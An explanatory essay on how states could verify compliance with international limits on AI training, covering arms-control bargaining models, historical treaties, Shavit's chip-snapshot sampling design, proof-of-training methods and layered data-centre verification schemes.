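# Verifying compliance with international AI agreements when states cannot see each other's AI work

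## Why states cannot simply trust or inspect each other

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep it. States that agree to limit AI, for instance by not training models above a certain size or by testing powerful models before wide release, would need some form of verification, because a state that holds back while its rival does not may end up weaker and no safer. Diplomacy has barely reached that point. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence" dialogue (ChinaTechNews, *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Unlike an incident channel, a limit on development would need something like inspectors. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could let the two countries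 agree on more.

### The same building, allowed or forbidden

AI developers first train a model, which sets its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. They then run the finished model to produce answers, code or images, which is called inference. Both stages use compute, a term for both the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the hardware that performs it. For the largest models, that hardware is AI chips, specialised data-centre processors such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines "large-scale" work as using thousands of high-end chips for several months.

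Work on that scale needs a big building and a lot of electricity, but finding the building does not reveal what is being trained there. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a model for public benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, since the same type of centrifuge can produce reactor fuel or weapons-grade uranium, depending on how long it runs and in what configuration. But instruments can measure uranium's enrichment level, whereas a chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as it did before. Baker and colleagues note that examining the AI products a state puts on the market would not help much either, because a violator could keep the forbidden model in-house.

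Researchers in this field borrow two terms from computer security. The Verifier checks compliance, and the Prover tries to demonstrate it, perhaps falsely. Under a treaty, each state is usually both. Shavit assumes a Prover will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant. The threat model in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes governments that spend billions of dollars trying to defeat the checks.

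The Prover and the Verifier have asymmetric information, meaning that the Prover knows something relevant to the bargain that the Verifier does not. This may be an action, such as a secret training run; a capability, such as how good a model is at finding flaws in software; or an intention, meaning how the state plans to use the model. Nobody can inspect an intention, but according to arms control theory, a well-monitored agreement can work without knowing it. A treaty can define capability through test scores, but current tests are limited, and even a perfect test is no use if the Verifier does not suspect that the model exists. Verification therefore depends mostly on detecting the action.

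### A model of when states can agree

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so seldom agree to limit their arms. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, some 2.2% of world production. Arms give them bargaining power, but they could in principle negotiate the settlement those arms would have produced and save the money. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can reveal its arms, unlike its resolve, by letting the other side look. With enough monitoring, the other side would catch any cheating and respond at once, so it would not matter whether either state had aggressive aims.

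In the model, two states bargain over the same disputed issues in every round. The monitoring state (the Verifier) starts each round by either offering a settlement or taking a costly action, such as war, sanctions or counter-arming, which ends the game. The other state (the Prover) decides whether to open itself to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then privately chooses whether to invest in arms. Everyone learns of a successful investment, but the Verifier detects a failed one only with probability τ, which is higher if the Prover has opened up. Monitoring in the model can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. The results would still hold with a modest rate of false alarms, though each one would punish an honest state and so make a deal harder to sustain.

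In a closed deal the Verifier relies on its own spies, satellites and intercepts. The Prover promises not to arm and receives a better settlement in return. Such a deal can hold if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W_n − V_p]

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight that a player gives the next round relative to this one | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one round's investment in arms succeeds | 0.2 |
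| τ | Chance that the Verifier detects an investment that has not succeeded | unknown |
| S | Surplus: what the deal saves the two sides together, compared with having no deal | 0.7 |
| k | Prover's cost of investing for one round | 0.1 |
| W_n | Prover's payoff from conflict once newly armed | W_n − V_p = 3 |
| V_p | Prover's payoff if the deal collapses and the Verifier punishes it | (as above) |

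The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the discounted chance of ending up armed instead of punished, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the most the Verifier can threaten to withhold from the Prover (the whole surplus), weighted by the chance that cheating is discovered. Cheating is discovered if it works (with probability λ) or if it fails and the Verifier sees it (with probability τ(1−λ)).

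The values in the table are invented to show the arithmetic. The temptation is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.44. The left side is 0.9 × 0.7 × (0.2 + 0.8τ), or 0.126 + 0.504τ, so the deal holds only if τ is at least about 0.62. If the prize is 2 instead of 3, a τ of about 0.27 is enough. If the prize stays at 3 but λ rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the required τ is above 1, which no monitoring can achieve. Coe and Vaynman exclude this last case by assuming that rounds are short, so little arming can happen before the Verifier can react. For AI, that assumption looks reasonable as long as a forbidden training run takes months. It would look much less reasonable if a few days of computing could be decisive.

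Dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, lowers τ because permitted activity hides forbidden activity. Coe and Vaynman compare warships, which are large and distinctive, with cyber weapons of similar impact. AI is clearly more like cyber weapons than warships.

### When more access does not help

If national intelligence cannot supply a high enough τ, the Prover can raise it by giving access or information: inspectors, overflights, reports. Coe and Vaynman call the result an open deal. The inequality above still applies, with the higher τ and with punishment payoffs that reflect what the Verifier could do to a state it has been inspecting. It sets a floor under transparency. A further condition sets a ceiling:

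1 + δW_o − k + δ[λW_n + (1−λ)V_c] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

Here W_o is the Verifier's payoff from attacking or counter-arming while the Prover is open to inspection, and V_c is the Prover's expected payoff if it shuts inspectors out and its first attempt to arm fails. The left side is the sum of what the Verifier could gain by exploiting its access and what the Prover could gain by shutting inspectors out and arming (the 1 is the round already under way). The right side is the total the two states have to share. If the left side is larger, no settlement will keep both states in the deal.

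More access raises both τ and W_o, which is the transparency–security trade-off. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. If W_o rises slowly, any level of access between the floor (the least that convinces the Verifier) and the ceiling (the most that is safe for the Prover) will work. If W_o rises quickly, the ceiling falls below the floor. Every level of access then leaves the Verifier unconvinced, the Prover unsafe, or both, so negotiating over the number of inspections doesn't help.

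Coe and Vaynman conclude that hidden information alone does not prevent a deal. If inspections revealed only whether the Prover was complying, the Prover would lose nothing by opening up until the Verifier was satisfied. A deal would then always exist, even if the temptation to cheat were strong and monitoring were imperfect. The obstacle is that the Verifier cannot credibly promise never to use what else its inspectors learn. In an appendix, they extend the model to two states that both arm and both inspect, which is the likelier arrangement for AI. In that case, a mutually open deal is impossible if the trade-off between transparency and security is too severe for either state.

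A state's refusal to admit inspectors therefore proves little. In the model, a state without a deal refuses inspection even when everybody already knows that it is arming, because openness would weaken it in a fight. The owner of an AI data centre has many similar reasons to refuse, since a rival's inspectors might copy its model weights, algorithms or users' data.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

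Coe and Vaynman test the model on three historical settings, chosen for their variety. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries, though this figure does not show how much of that spending the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman rely mostly on what officials wrote and said at the time about cheating, spying and inspection.

Iraq between 1990 and 2003 is the worst case. The country had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003. American intelligence had missed much of Iraq's nuclear effort before the 1991 Gulf War, so the United States would not accept a deal without thorough inspections. Such inspections could have shown whether Iraq was complying, but they could also have exposed Saddam Hussein to attack. The CIA had penetrated earlier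 inspection teams, and Washington was backing attempts to overthrow him. He lived in palaces big enough to hide weapons work, and the office responsible for concealing the programmes also handled his personal security. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly read the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman claim that there would have been no war without this trade-off between inspection and security. Nobody can test that claim, but the recordings are hard to reconcile with the idea that Iraq resisted only because it had weapons to hide.

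The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 capped large warships without providing for inspection. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring guns. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor without inspectors, since a state could call up conscripts quickly and convert a civil aircraft factory to make bombers. Inspectors could monitor such changes, as they had in Germany after the First World War. But Britain refused to admit them because its stocks of war material had run so low that ministers feared France would stop believing British security guarantees if anyone saw "the bareness of the cupboard".

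In 1964 the United States proposed freezing missile numbers and verifying the freeze through extensive inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected and American officials privately disliked as well. In 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, which limited missile launchers without any inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit reconnaissance satellites, whose images let analysts reliably count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so negotiators limited launchers instead. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, put more weight on a change in the rockets. In 1962 American analysts had noted that Soviet space launches and military missiles shared boosters and launch sites. By 1971 the missiles stood in hardened silos, the space rockets had grown larger, and analysts could easily tell them apart. The two explanations are largely compatible, but they suggest different remedies,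 either better sensors or a technology whose permitted and forbidden versions look different.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the open deal among these cases, banned missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night and escape satellites. In the first round of talks, the Americans proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but they backed away after considering what that meant for their own factories. Officials nicknamed it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because Soviet inspectors could have demanded entry to a breakfast-cereal plant. The second round settled on continuous monitoring at the gates of one production site on each side, alongside other, more restricted inspections. At the Soviet plant, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had identical first stages, so an X-ray sensor told them apart by the dimensions of the second stage, without anyone opening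 a canister. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were hiding disorder more than secrets. The narrower inspections and this change of view eased the trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets, though the Americans understood that some violations could still go undetected. Even with the narrower inspections, Soviet officials later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

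### Where AI falls

A sensor at a factory gate can detect missiles because they have measurable dimensions. Vaynman and Volpe use two properties to judge which technologies suit such solutions. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on a technology's physical features, how engineers develop it, how armed forces deploy it and how quickly a civilian version converts to a military one. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy rely on the technology. A Verifier must see more of a technology with low distinguishability, and whatever it sees will expose more if the technology is highly integrated.

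| | Narrow range of uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles after 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships, aircraft: deals that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology, satellites after 1970: the "dead zone" |

A study of 24 armament technologies found almost no agreements covering those whose military and civilian uses are both widespread and hard to tell apart. The one exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has had severe verification problems. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Reagan administration judged that the inspections needed to determine a spacecraft's purpose would reveal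 too much about American space systems.

Verifying nuclear agreements initially posed a problem much like the one AI poses now. An American official wrote in 1967 that intelligence could often find nuclear facilities but usually could not determine what went on inside them without inspection. States still accepted inspectors. Nuclear technology has few uses and is separate from other technologies, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns almost nothing about tanks or aircraft. West Germany worried about Soviet industrial espionage, but it also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that the West Germans were not building a bomb.

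AI has no such isolation, and Vaynman and Volpe expect it to fall in the dead zone. Any sign of military purpose would be hidden in source code, and states would hesitate to show code that both their armed forces and their commercial products use. They suggest agreements on behaviour instead of capabilities, though states could then respond only after the damage is done. NIPP (2026), the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, goes further and argues that treating AI as a class of weapons for inspectors to count and cap is a category error, because AI is a general-purpose capability.

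Vaynman and Volpe's forecast for AI extends their theory to a kind of technology that their data do not cover. Their 24 cases are weapons and weapon platforms. They excluded components and enabling technologies, giving the microprocessor as an example. Their forecast also concerns military applications of AI, whereas a treaty on large training runs would regulate a large amount of computing in a particular place.

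The main reply to this problem is that chips are physical objects, even if code may be invisible. Sastry and colleagues make this case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Large clusters are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of power. Suppliers can withhold chips much more easily than data, algorithms or trained models. Computing power is also measurable, and a handful of firms dominate key steps in making the chips. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, likewise describes compute as one of the most promising places to verify what developers do. Baker's earlier *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is cautiously optimistic based on the nuclear record, provided that states prepare in advance and rely on hardware. A commentary in War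 on the Rocks applies Vaynman and Volpe's scheme directly and finds that frontier compute fits none of its precedents neatly, because a training cluster is a physical object.

The reply is sound but limited. It moves AI some way out of the dead zone on whether a cluster exists and how much it could compute, but does much less to establish what the cluster did. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that instruments for the INF Treaty could identify a missile type from its neutron signature, a measurement any trained expert could check, whereas no comparable measurement shows in advance that an AI system will do harm.

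States could avoid the difficulty by limiting chips regardless of their use. Coe and Vaynman mention a hypothetical interwar equivalent, a ban on all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have verified it without inspections, but it would have badly damaged part of the economy. Similarly, a cap on all large clusters would be easier to verify than a rule about what runs on them, but it would restrict medical research and weather modeling as well as the forbidden training. States that want to keep the legitimate uses have to find out what the chips computed while learning as little else as possible. Shavit's proposal for doing this begins with inspecting a random sample of the chips.

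## Shavit's 2023 design for detecting a forbidden training run

A chip normally keeps no trace of its past work, so Shavit would have it occasionally record the model it is working on. The Chinchilla in his title is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, using about 5.8×10²³ FLOP, to show how best to divide compute between a model's size and its training data. Shavit also uses the name for larger hypothetical models built the same way. His main example, "Chinchilla-280B", would have 280 billion weights and take 9.9×10²⁴ FLOP to train.

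### Snapshots, transcripts and a registry

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights into shards and put one on each chip. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) interrupts the work at random moments, about once every ten days in his examples. It copies the shard to the Prover's storage and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that commits the Prover to that shard without revealing it. The hash stays on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to, or goes to a server the Verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because a Prover who knew when the next copy was due could load harmless weights just before it.

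A shard is a list of millions or billions of numbers, and on its own it reveals almost nothing about the run that produced it. The Prover therefore keeps a training transcript for every run, containing the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved during training. Training is nearly deterministic, so repeating it from the same transcript produces nearly the same weights. Shavit thinks it is plausible that nobody could find a second, legitimate transcript that leads to the same shard. If he is right, a Prover who has to account for a shard must disclose the real run. To protect trade secrets, the Prover at first hands over only hashes of the transcript. The underlying data go to an isolated cluster that both sides trust, which re-runs parts of the training and reports a pass or a fail.

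The inspectors also need to know which chips exist. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the size used for efficient AI chips. An international body could therefore count the chips there and record each one's owner in a registry. Inspectors would pick chips at random from the registry and examine them on site or at a neutral location. They would check the serial number, read the hashes and look for tampering. Shavit concedes that a state with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security, but expects most such attacks to leave visible damage.

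| What a violator might do | What should catch it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Train on chips the inspectors do not know about | The registry | Monitors know every advanced chip factory and can follow the chips afterwards |
| Disable or fake the snapshots | Physical inspection | Tampering leaves marks, and the chipmaker has not helped the violator |
| Keep quiet about the chips involved | Random sampling | The run is large and inspectors see enough chips |
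| Submit a false transcript | Re-running parts of the training | The Verifier has a test that false transcripts fail |
| Submit the true transcript | Comparing it with the rules | The rule concerns something a transcript shows, such as compute, data or test scores |

A violator could escape detection if any one of these assumptions failed. The second is doubtful at present. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the security features that isolate and encrypt work on current chips typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Meeting the fourth is an unsolved research problem.

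Shavit adds that a Prover's refusal to cooperate would indicate guilt, as in a financial audit. That may be true of a company facing its regulator, but the case of Iraq suggests that a state's refusal is not reliable evidence of guilt.

### How many chips to inspect

The Verifier wants a probability p of finding at least one chip that took part in the forbidden run and logged a snapshot of it. The number of chips to inspect in each period is

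s ≥ [ln(1−p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC))(1 − e^(−f·T_m)))] · T_m/T

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each inspection period | about 63 |
| p | Chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | Size of run that the rule forbids, in FLOP | 9.9×10²⁴ |
| a | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day | 8.64×10¹⁹ (an Nvidia H100) |
| T | Length of the forbidden run, in days | 365 |
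| C | Chips the Prover owns | 100,000 |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| T_m | Length of an inspection period, in days | 30 |

A Prover who spreads the run over a year needs H/(aT) = 314 chips, or 0.31% of the 100,000. A chip logs three snapshots a month on average, so the chance that it has logged at least one is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. A single inspection therefore has about a 0.3% chance of finding evidence. Reaching 90% takes 771 inspections over the year, about 63 a month, and 771 is the figure in Shavit's table. (The table's caption gives T as 30 days, but its numbers fit a run of one year.)

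Training faster does not help the Prover. To finish in 30 days, it would need 3,819 chips, and that month's 63 inspections would still have a 90% chance of finding one of them. Shavit also finds that stretching a run to 100 times its length, on fewer chips, lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%.

The guarantee covers only training runs of 2H FLOP or more, although the threshold is H. A snapshot from the first H FLOP doesn't prove a violation, because the Prover could have stopped there, so the formula counts only the compute after that point. A Verifier who wants to catch runs of size H has to halve H in the formula, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

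With these values of p, f and T_m, the number of inspections needed each year is about 2.4 times the number of forbidden runs that the whole stock of chips could complete in a year. For the entire world, Shavit assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a 9.9×10²⁴ FLOP run among them would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employed in 2021. Treating the world as a single Prover also covers cases where several states or firms each contribute a few chips to a shared run. But the rate of 1,000 chips per inspector is a guess, and the total excludes the staff needed to maintain the registry and verify transcripts.

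### The same sum with 2026 numbers

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that the world's AI chips had a combined capacity of more than 15 million H100s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the estimate to January 2026. Epoch converts other chips into H100s by comparing their rated speeds. This suits the formula because the result depends almost entirely on total capacity (a times C), rather than on the number of physical chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites Epoch's estimate that a recent training run, for OpenAI's GPT-5, took 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP. The table applies Shavit's formula to these figures, with his other assumptions unchanged.

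| World stock, in H100s | Forbidden run (H) | Inspections a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million (Shavit's assumption) | 9.9×10²⁴ FLOP | 232,000 | 232 |
| 15 million (January 2026) | 9.9×10²⁴ | 116,000 | 116 |
| 15 million | 6.6×10²⁵ (GPT-5) | 17,400 | 17 |
| 15 million | 10²⁴ | 1.15 million | 1,150 |
| 45 million | 9.9×10²⁴ | 347,000 | 347 |

Runs at the frontier have become easier to catch because they take up more of the world's stock. A limit at the size of GPT-5 would need about 17 inspectors, or 35 if H is halved to close the gap at the threshold. However, a fixed limit needs more inspectors every year as the stock grows. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. If it triples again, the inspectorate would have to be larger than the IAEA's 280, as the last row shows. A stricter limit would also need more inspectors. Rahman describes a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues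 to ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take more than a thousand.

These figures could be off by a factor of two or more. Shavit counts 16-bit arithmetic, but an H100 is rated for nearly twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. A run that used 8-bit arithmetic throughout could therefore use about half the chips, and finding it would take about twice as many inspections. But Shavit also assumes that every chip works at full speed. Chips in real runs work more slowly, so those runs need more chips and are easier to find. Either way, states could probably afford enough inspectors unless the limit is very low. It is less clear what the inspectors could prove with the snapshots they find.

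### Proving that a transcript is true

Shavit starts from a method for settling who owns a model. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues have the owner save a transcript of the training, reasoning that only the real trainer would have one. The Verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training steps between them, and accepts the transcript if each repetition ends close enough to the recorded checkpoint. The Verifier has to allow a margin because small hardware differences make even honest repetitions diverge, but that margin also gives a forger some room. Later papers described forgeries that passed. Fang wrote one of them, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), with Jia and the other inventors of the method.

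A treaty needs something stronger, which Shavit calls Proof-of-Training-Transcript. He defines it as a pair of procedures: R, which the Prover follows when training and reporting, and V, which the Verifier runs on the transcript and the resulting weights. The definition has these parts:

- V accepts a true transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small.
- A transcript counts as a forgery if its data differ from the true data by at least δ₃ insertions or deletions, or its settings differ by at least δ₄ on some measure of distance.
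- The pair is J-efficient if V takes at most J time.
- It is F-hard if no forging method that takes less than F time produces a transcript that V accepts with probability above 1 − δ₂.

If δ₂ is small, the last condition as written rules out only forgeries that almost always pass, which is surely weaker than Shavit intended. A later paper, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), instead requires the Verifier to reject every feasible forgery with high probability.

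This problem is harder than Proof-of-Learning because a treaty violator is better placed to forge a transcript than someone falsely claiming to own a model. The false claimant never trained the model, and gains little if faking the transcript costs more than training would have. A treaty violator has the true transcript to work from, having run the training itself, and a government might gladly pay for twice the compute to hide a forbidden run. The Verifier may also hold just one shard of the weights.

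Shavit suggests partial defences. The Prover could be required to generate its starting weights from a short random seed, so that it cannot pass off a half-trained model as a fresh start. It could also log a hash of its data and settings before training begins, when it cannot yet know which weights the chips will record. The Verifier could keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger cannot know every test a transcript must pass. Shavit has no proof that these defences would be enough, and leaves the problem open.

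### Where the transcript problem stands

Choi and colleagues addressed a narrower problem, proving which data went into a model but not which settings. Their method derives the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset, so changing a single bit of the data changes both the starting weights and the order of training. This makes it hard for a Prover to fit a false dataset to a finished model. They also found that language models briefly memorise the data they have just been trained on. A checkpoint should therefore do unusually well on the data that the transcript lists immediately before it.

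They tested this mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. Checking 1% of the data took about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. The check exposed transcripts that joined two separate runs, contained invented checkpoints, or claimed more data than the Prover had used. It could not expose data that the Prover had used but left out of the transcript, because the Verifier has no copy of that data to test. Re-running a segment of the training reveals such additions, but only if the Verifier picks the right segment, so modest additions in a few places can escape detection. This is a serious weakness for a treaty, because a violator would mainly want to hide forbidden training inside a permitted run.

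Later methods do better on that point. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) attacked three earlier checks, including the memorisation test, with a forger who knows the rules of the check. Each check failed in at least one setting. Their own method stopped every attack they tried. It compares gradients, the corrections that training applies to the weights, between the original run and the repetition. But they designed it for companies that rent training from an outside provider. The checkers can see the data, and a provider caught cheating loses a deposit, which would hardly deter a government.

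Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record a compact fingerprint of the weights at every training step and replay about 1% of the steps. On models of up to 2 billion weights, they detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time once the changes were large enough to matter. In their multi-chip tests, training took at most 19% longer. The fast version relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machines, and it works only if the trainer cannot alter that program. That may be good enough for the public leaderboard of research models that Liu and Sharma built, but it is weak protection against a state's cyber agency.

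The tests have improved considerably since 2023, but none meets Shavit's definition when the adversary is a state, and the largest models are hundreds of times bigger than those in the experiments. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and placed proof of training among the least mature, though it is needed most for treaty verification. Shavit set aside cryptographic proofs as too slow. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) disagree in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* and expect a deployable proof of concept within about three years.

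### Old chips, exempt chips and copied models

When Shavit wrote, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security hardware his design needs. He expected these chips to matter less as faster ones arrived. Older chips do lose importance quickly. By January 2026, the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder. But newer chips help only if they log snapshots, and in 2025 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that this capability was one to five years away. Until manufacturers build it into new chips or a firmware update adds it to those already in use, effectively all AI chips will remain unmonitored.

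Shavit would exempt some chips at first, because firmware cannot easily tell AI training from climate modelling and because schools or small laboratories might find compliance too expensive. His guarantee then covers only the chips that the Prover lets the Verifier monitor. In his example, 314 chips are enough for the forbidden run, and exempting 1% of the 100,000 chips would free 1,000. At full speed, 1% of the January 2026 world stock could complete about 70 runs the size of GPT-5 in a year. Any exemption would have to be tiny, or limited to chips that cannot work together.

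Even that last restriction is now less secure. Rahman modelled training spread over many small sites with ordinary internet connections and found it feasible, though inefficient, at sizes above several legal thresholds. Spreading training out this way defeats a rule that ignores small groups of chips, but it does not defeat Shavit's sampling if the chips are in the registry, because inspectors choose chips rather than buildings.

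Shavit's system is not designed to catch small training runs. Finding a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, among 10 million H100s would take 2.4 million inspections a year. Shavit also accepts that the system cannot cover personal computers, because monitoring them would require surveillance he considers unethical. The system therefore misses the fine-tuning of existing models and harmful models that need little compute, such as those that steer a terrorist's drone.

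The system also cannot recall a model once it has been trained. It aims to catch a run within 30 days of its end, and by then the violator could have copied the weights, which can run on consumer hardware. Under Coe and Vaynman's theory, the Verifier must react before the violator benefits from cheating, and a month may be too late. Shavit proposes setting the detection threshold H at a fraction of the real limit and inspecting continuously, to catch the run while it is under way. Setting H at a tenth of the limit takes ten times as many inspections.

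### Reinforcement learning and inference

The design assumes that the most capable models need very large training runs. In 2023 that mainly meant pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a huge, fixed collection of text. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well. This weakens the assumption but doesn't overturn it, because Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues still describe pre-training as the largest single block of training compute.

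Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for the transcripts, because the model generates its own training data as it goes and the Prover cannot commit in advance to data that do not exist yet. The sampling still works, since chips used for reinforcement learning hold the model's weights and would log them as usual. Shavit recognized this problem with the transcripts, and Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their method for the same reason. Yet one of Shavit's examples of a rule worth enforcing is a limit on reinforcement learning for writing code. Liu and Sharma's fingerprints could in principle cover the updates to the weights, but not the inference that produces the data.

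Inference also weakens the link between training and capability, because a developer can often get better results from a finished model by letting it work on a problem for longer, and limits on training compute do not restrict this. With heavy inference, inspectors would also find many snapshots of finished models. Shavit considered these the easy case, because the Verifier can match them to a model the Prover has already declared. But the match does not show what the model's outputs were for, and they could be used to train another model. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) instead proposes checking that a data centre's work divides into separate compartments, and argues that inference divides this way naturally while frontier training cannot. If so, a Prover could rule out a forbidden run without revealing what its models were doing.

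## Checking declared computing without exposing its secrets

Shavit's design looks for one kind of violation, a large training run on registered chips. An agreement might also limit which models a state runs and what it uses them for. Baker and colleagues break this wider problem into four questions:

- Did the declared computing really produce the models and outputs that the Prover attributes to it?
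- Do the declared models, data and code obey the rules?
- Does the declared work account for everything that the known data centres did?
- Does the Prover have hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips?

Declared computing is the computing a state reports to the Verifier, preferably in a form that hides its content. Equipment at a known data centre can help answer every question except the one about hidden sites.

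Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The three technical layers are features built into chips, taps on network cables, and analogue sensors. Each layer, once complete, should be able to verify compliance on its own, so a violator would have to defeat all six. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible fix for every problem they identified, but they expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

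### Chips, cables and sensors

The on-chip layer includes Shavit's snapshots. It also includes secure boot, which stops a chip from running unapproved software, and Confidential Computing, which encrypts work in progress and lets the chip sign a statement of what it is running. This layer could give a more detailed view than any other, but both states have to trust the chip, and at least one of them probably didn't make it. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya argues that researchers should mostly stop trying to build AI chips that two rivals can both trust. A saboteur can compromise a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, which adds no circuits and is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades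 to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable so someone can later compare it with what the Prover declared. States could add taps to chips they already own, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware beside the chips.

Baker and colleagues would use analogue sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power use, to check whether a data centre has declared all its computing. The Verifier estimates the total amount of computing from the readings, repeats some of the declared jobs to confirm that they were real, and checks whether the declared jobs add up to the total. If the readings imply 100 units of work and the Prover has declared 80, the Prover has to explain the other 20. The explanation may be innocent, such as inefficient code, so the Verifier needs a good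 model of how much work a data centre should get out of its electricity. Building one is an open research problem.

### One request, from cable to verdict

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap that neither side has to trust without checking. Cankaya's draft describes a whole system built around it. Suppose a customer asks a declared model to summarise a document.

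1. **Record.** The request enters the data centre through a tapped cable and the answer leaves the same way. The tap copies both, mixed in with all the other traffic, and does not identify where one job ends and the next begins.
2. **Commit.** The tap hashes the traffic in small groups and sends the Verifier only the hashes. The optical fibre that carries them splits in two, so the Prover receives an identical copy, recalculates the hashes and confirms that nothing else has left.
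3. **Store.** The Prover keeps the traffic, along with a list of claims about which hashes belong to which job and how the chips ran it.
4. **Sample.** Later, the Verifier picks hashes at random, and the Prover has to produce the data that match them.
5. **Repeat.** The data go into a sealed room inside the Prover's own facility. It holds at least three machines from separate supply chains: one that the Prover trusts, one that the Verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each machine repeats the job, compares the answer with the recorded one, and checks that the model and its use are permitted.
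6. **Release.** If the machines agree, a very short result goes to both sides. When all is well it contains only the hashes that the Verifier picked. Otherwise it can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

The result is little more than a pass or fail. If the Prover cannot produce matching data, it fails outright. If rerunning the computation gives a different answer from the recorded one, either the Prover made a false declaration or there was a technical fault. If the machines' results differ from each other, the machines release nothing and both sides investigate.

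The tap also has to stop the Prover from sneaking results out in traffic that looks ordinary. The sender can fill some fields of an internet packet with arbitrary numbers, so the tap overwrites them with random ones. If one side chose these numbers alone, it could use them to send messages, so both sides contribute to each number and commit to their contributions before revealing them.

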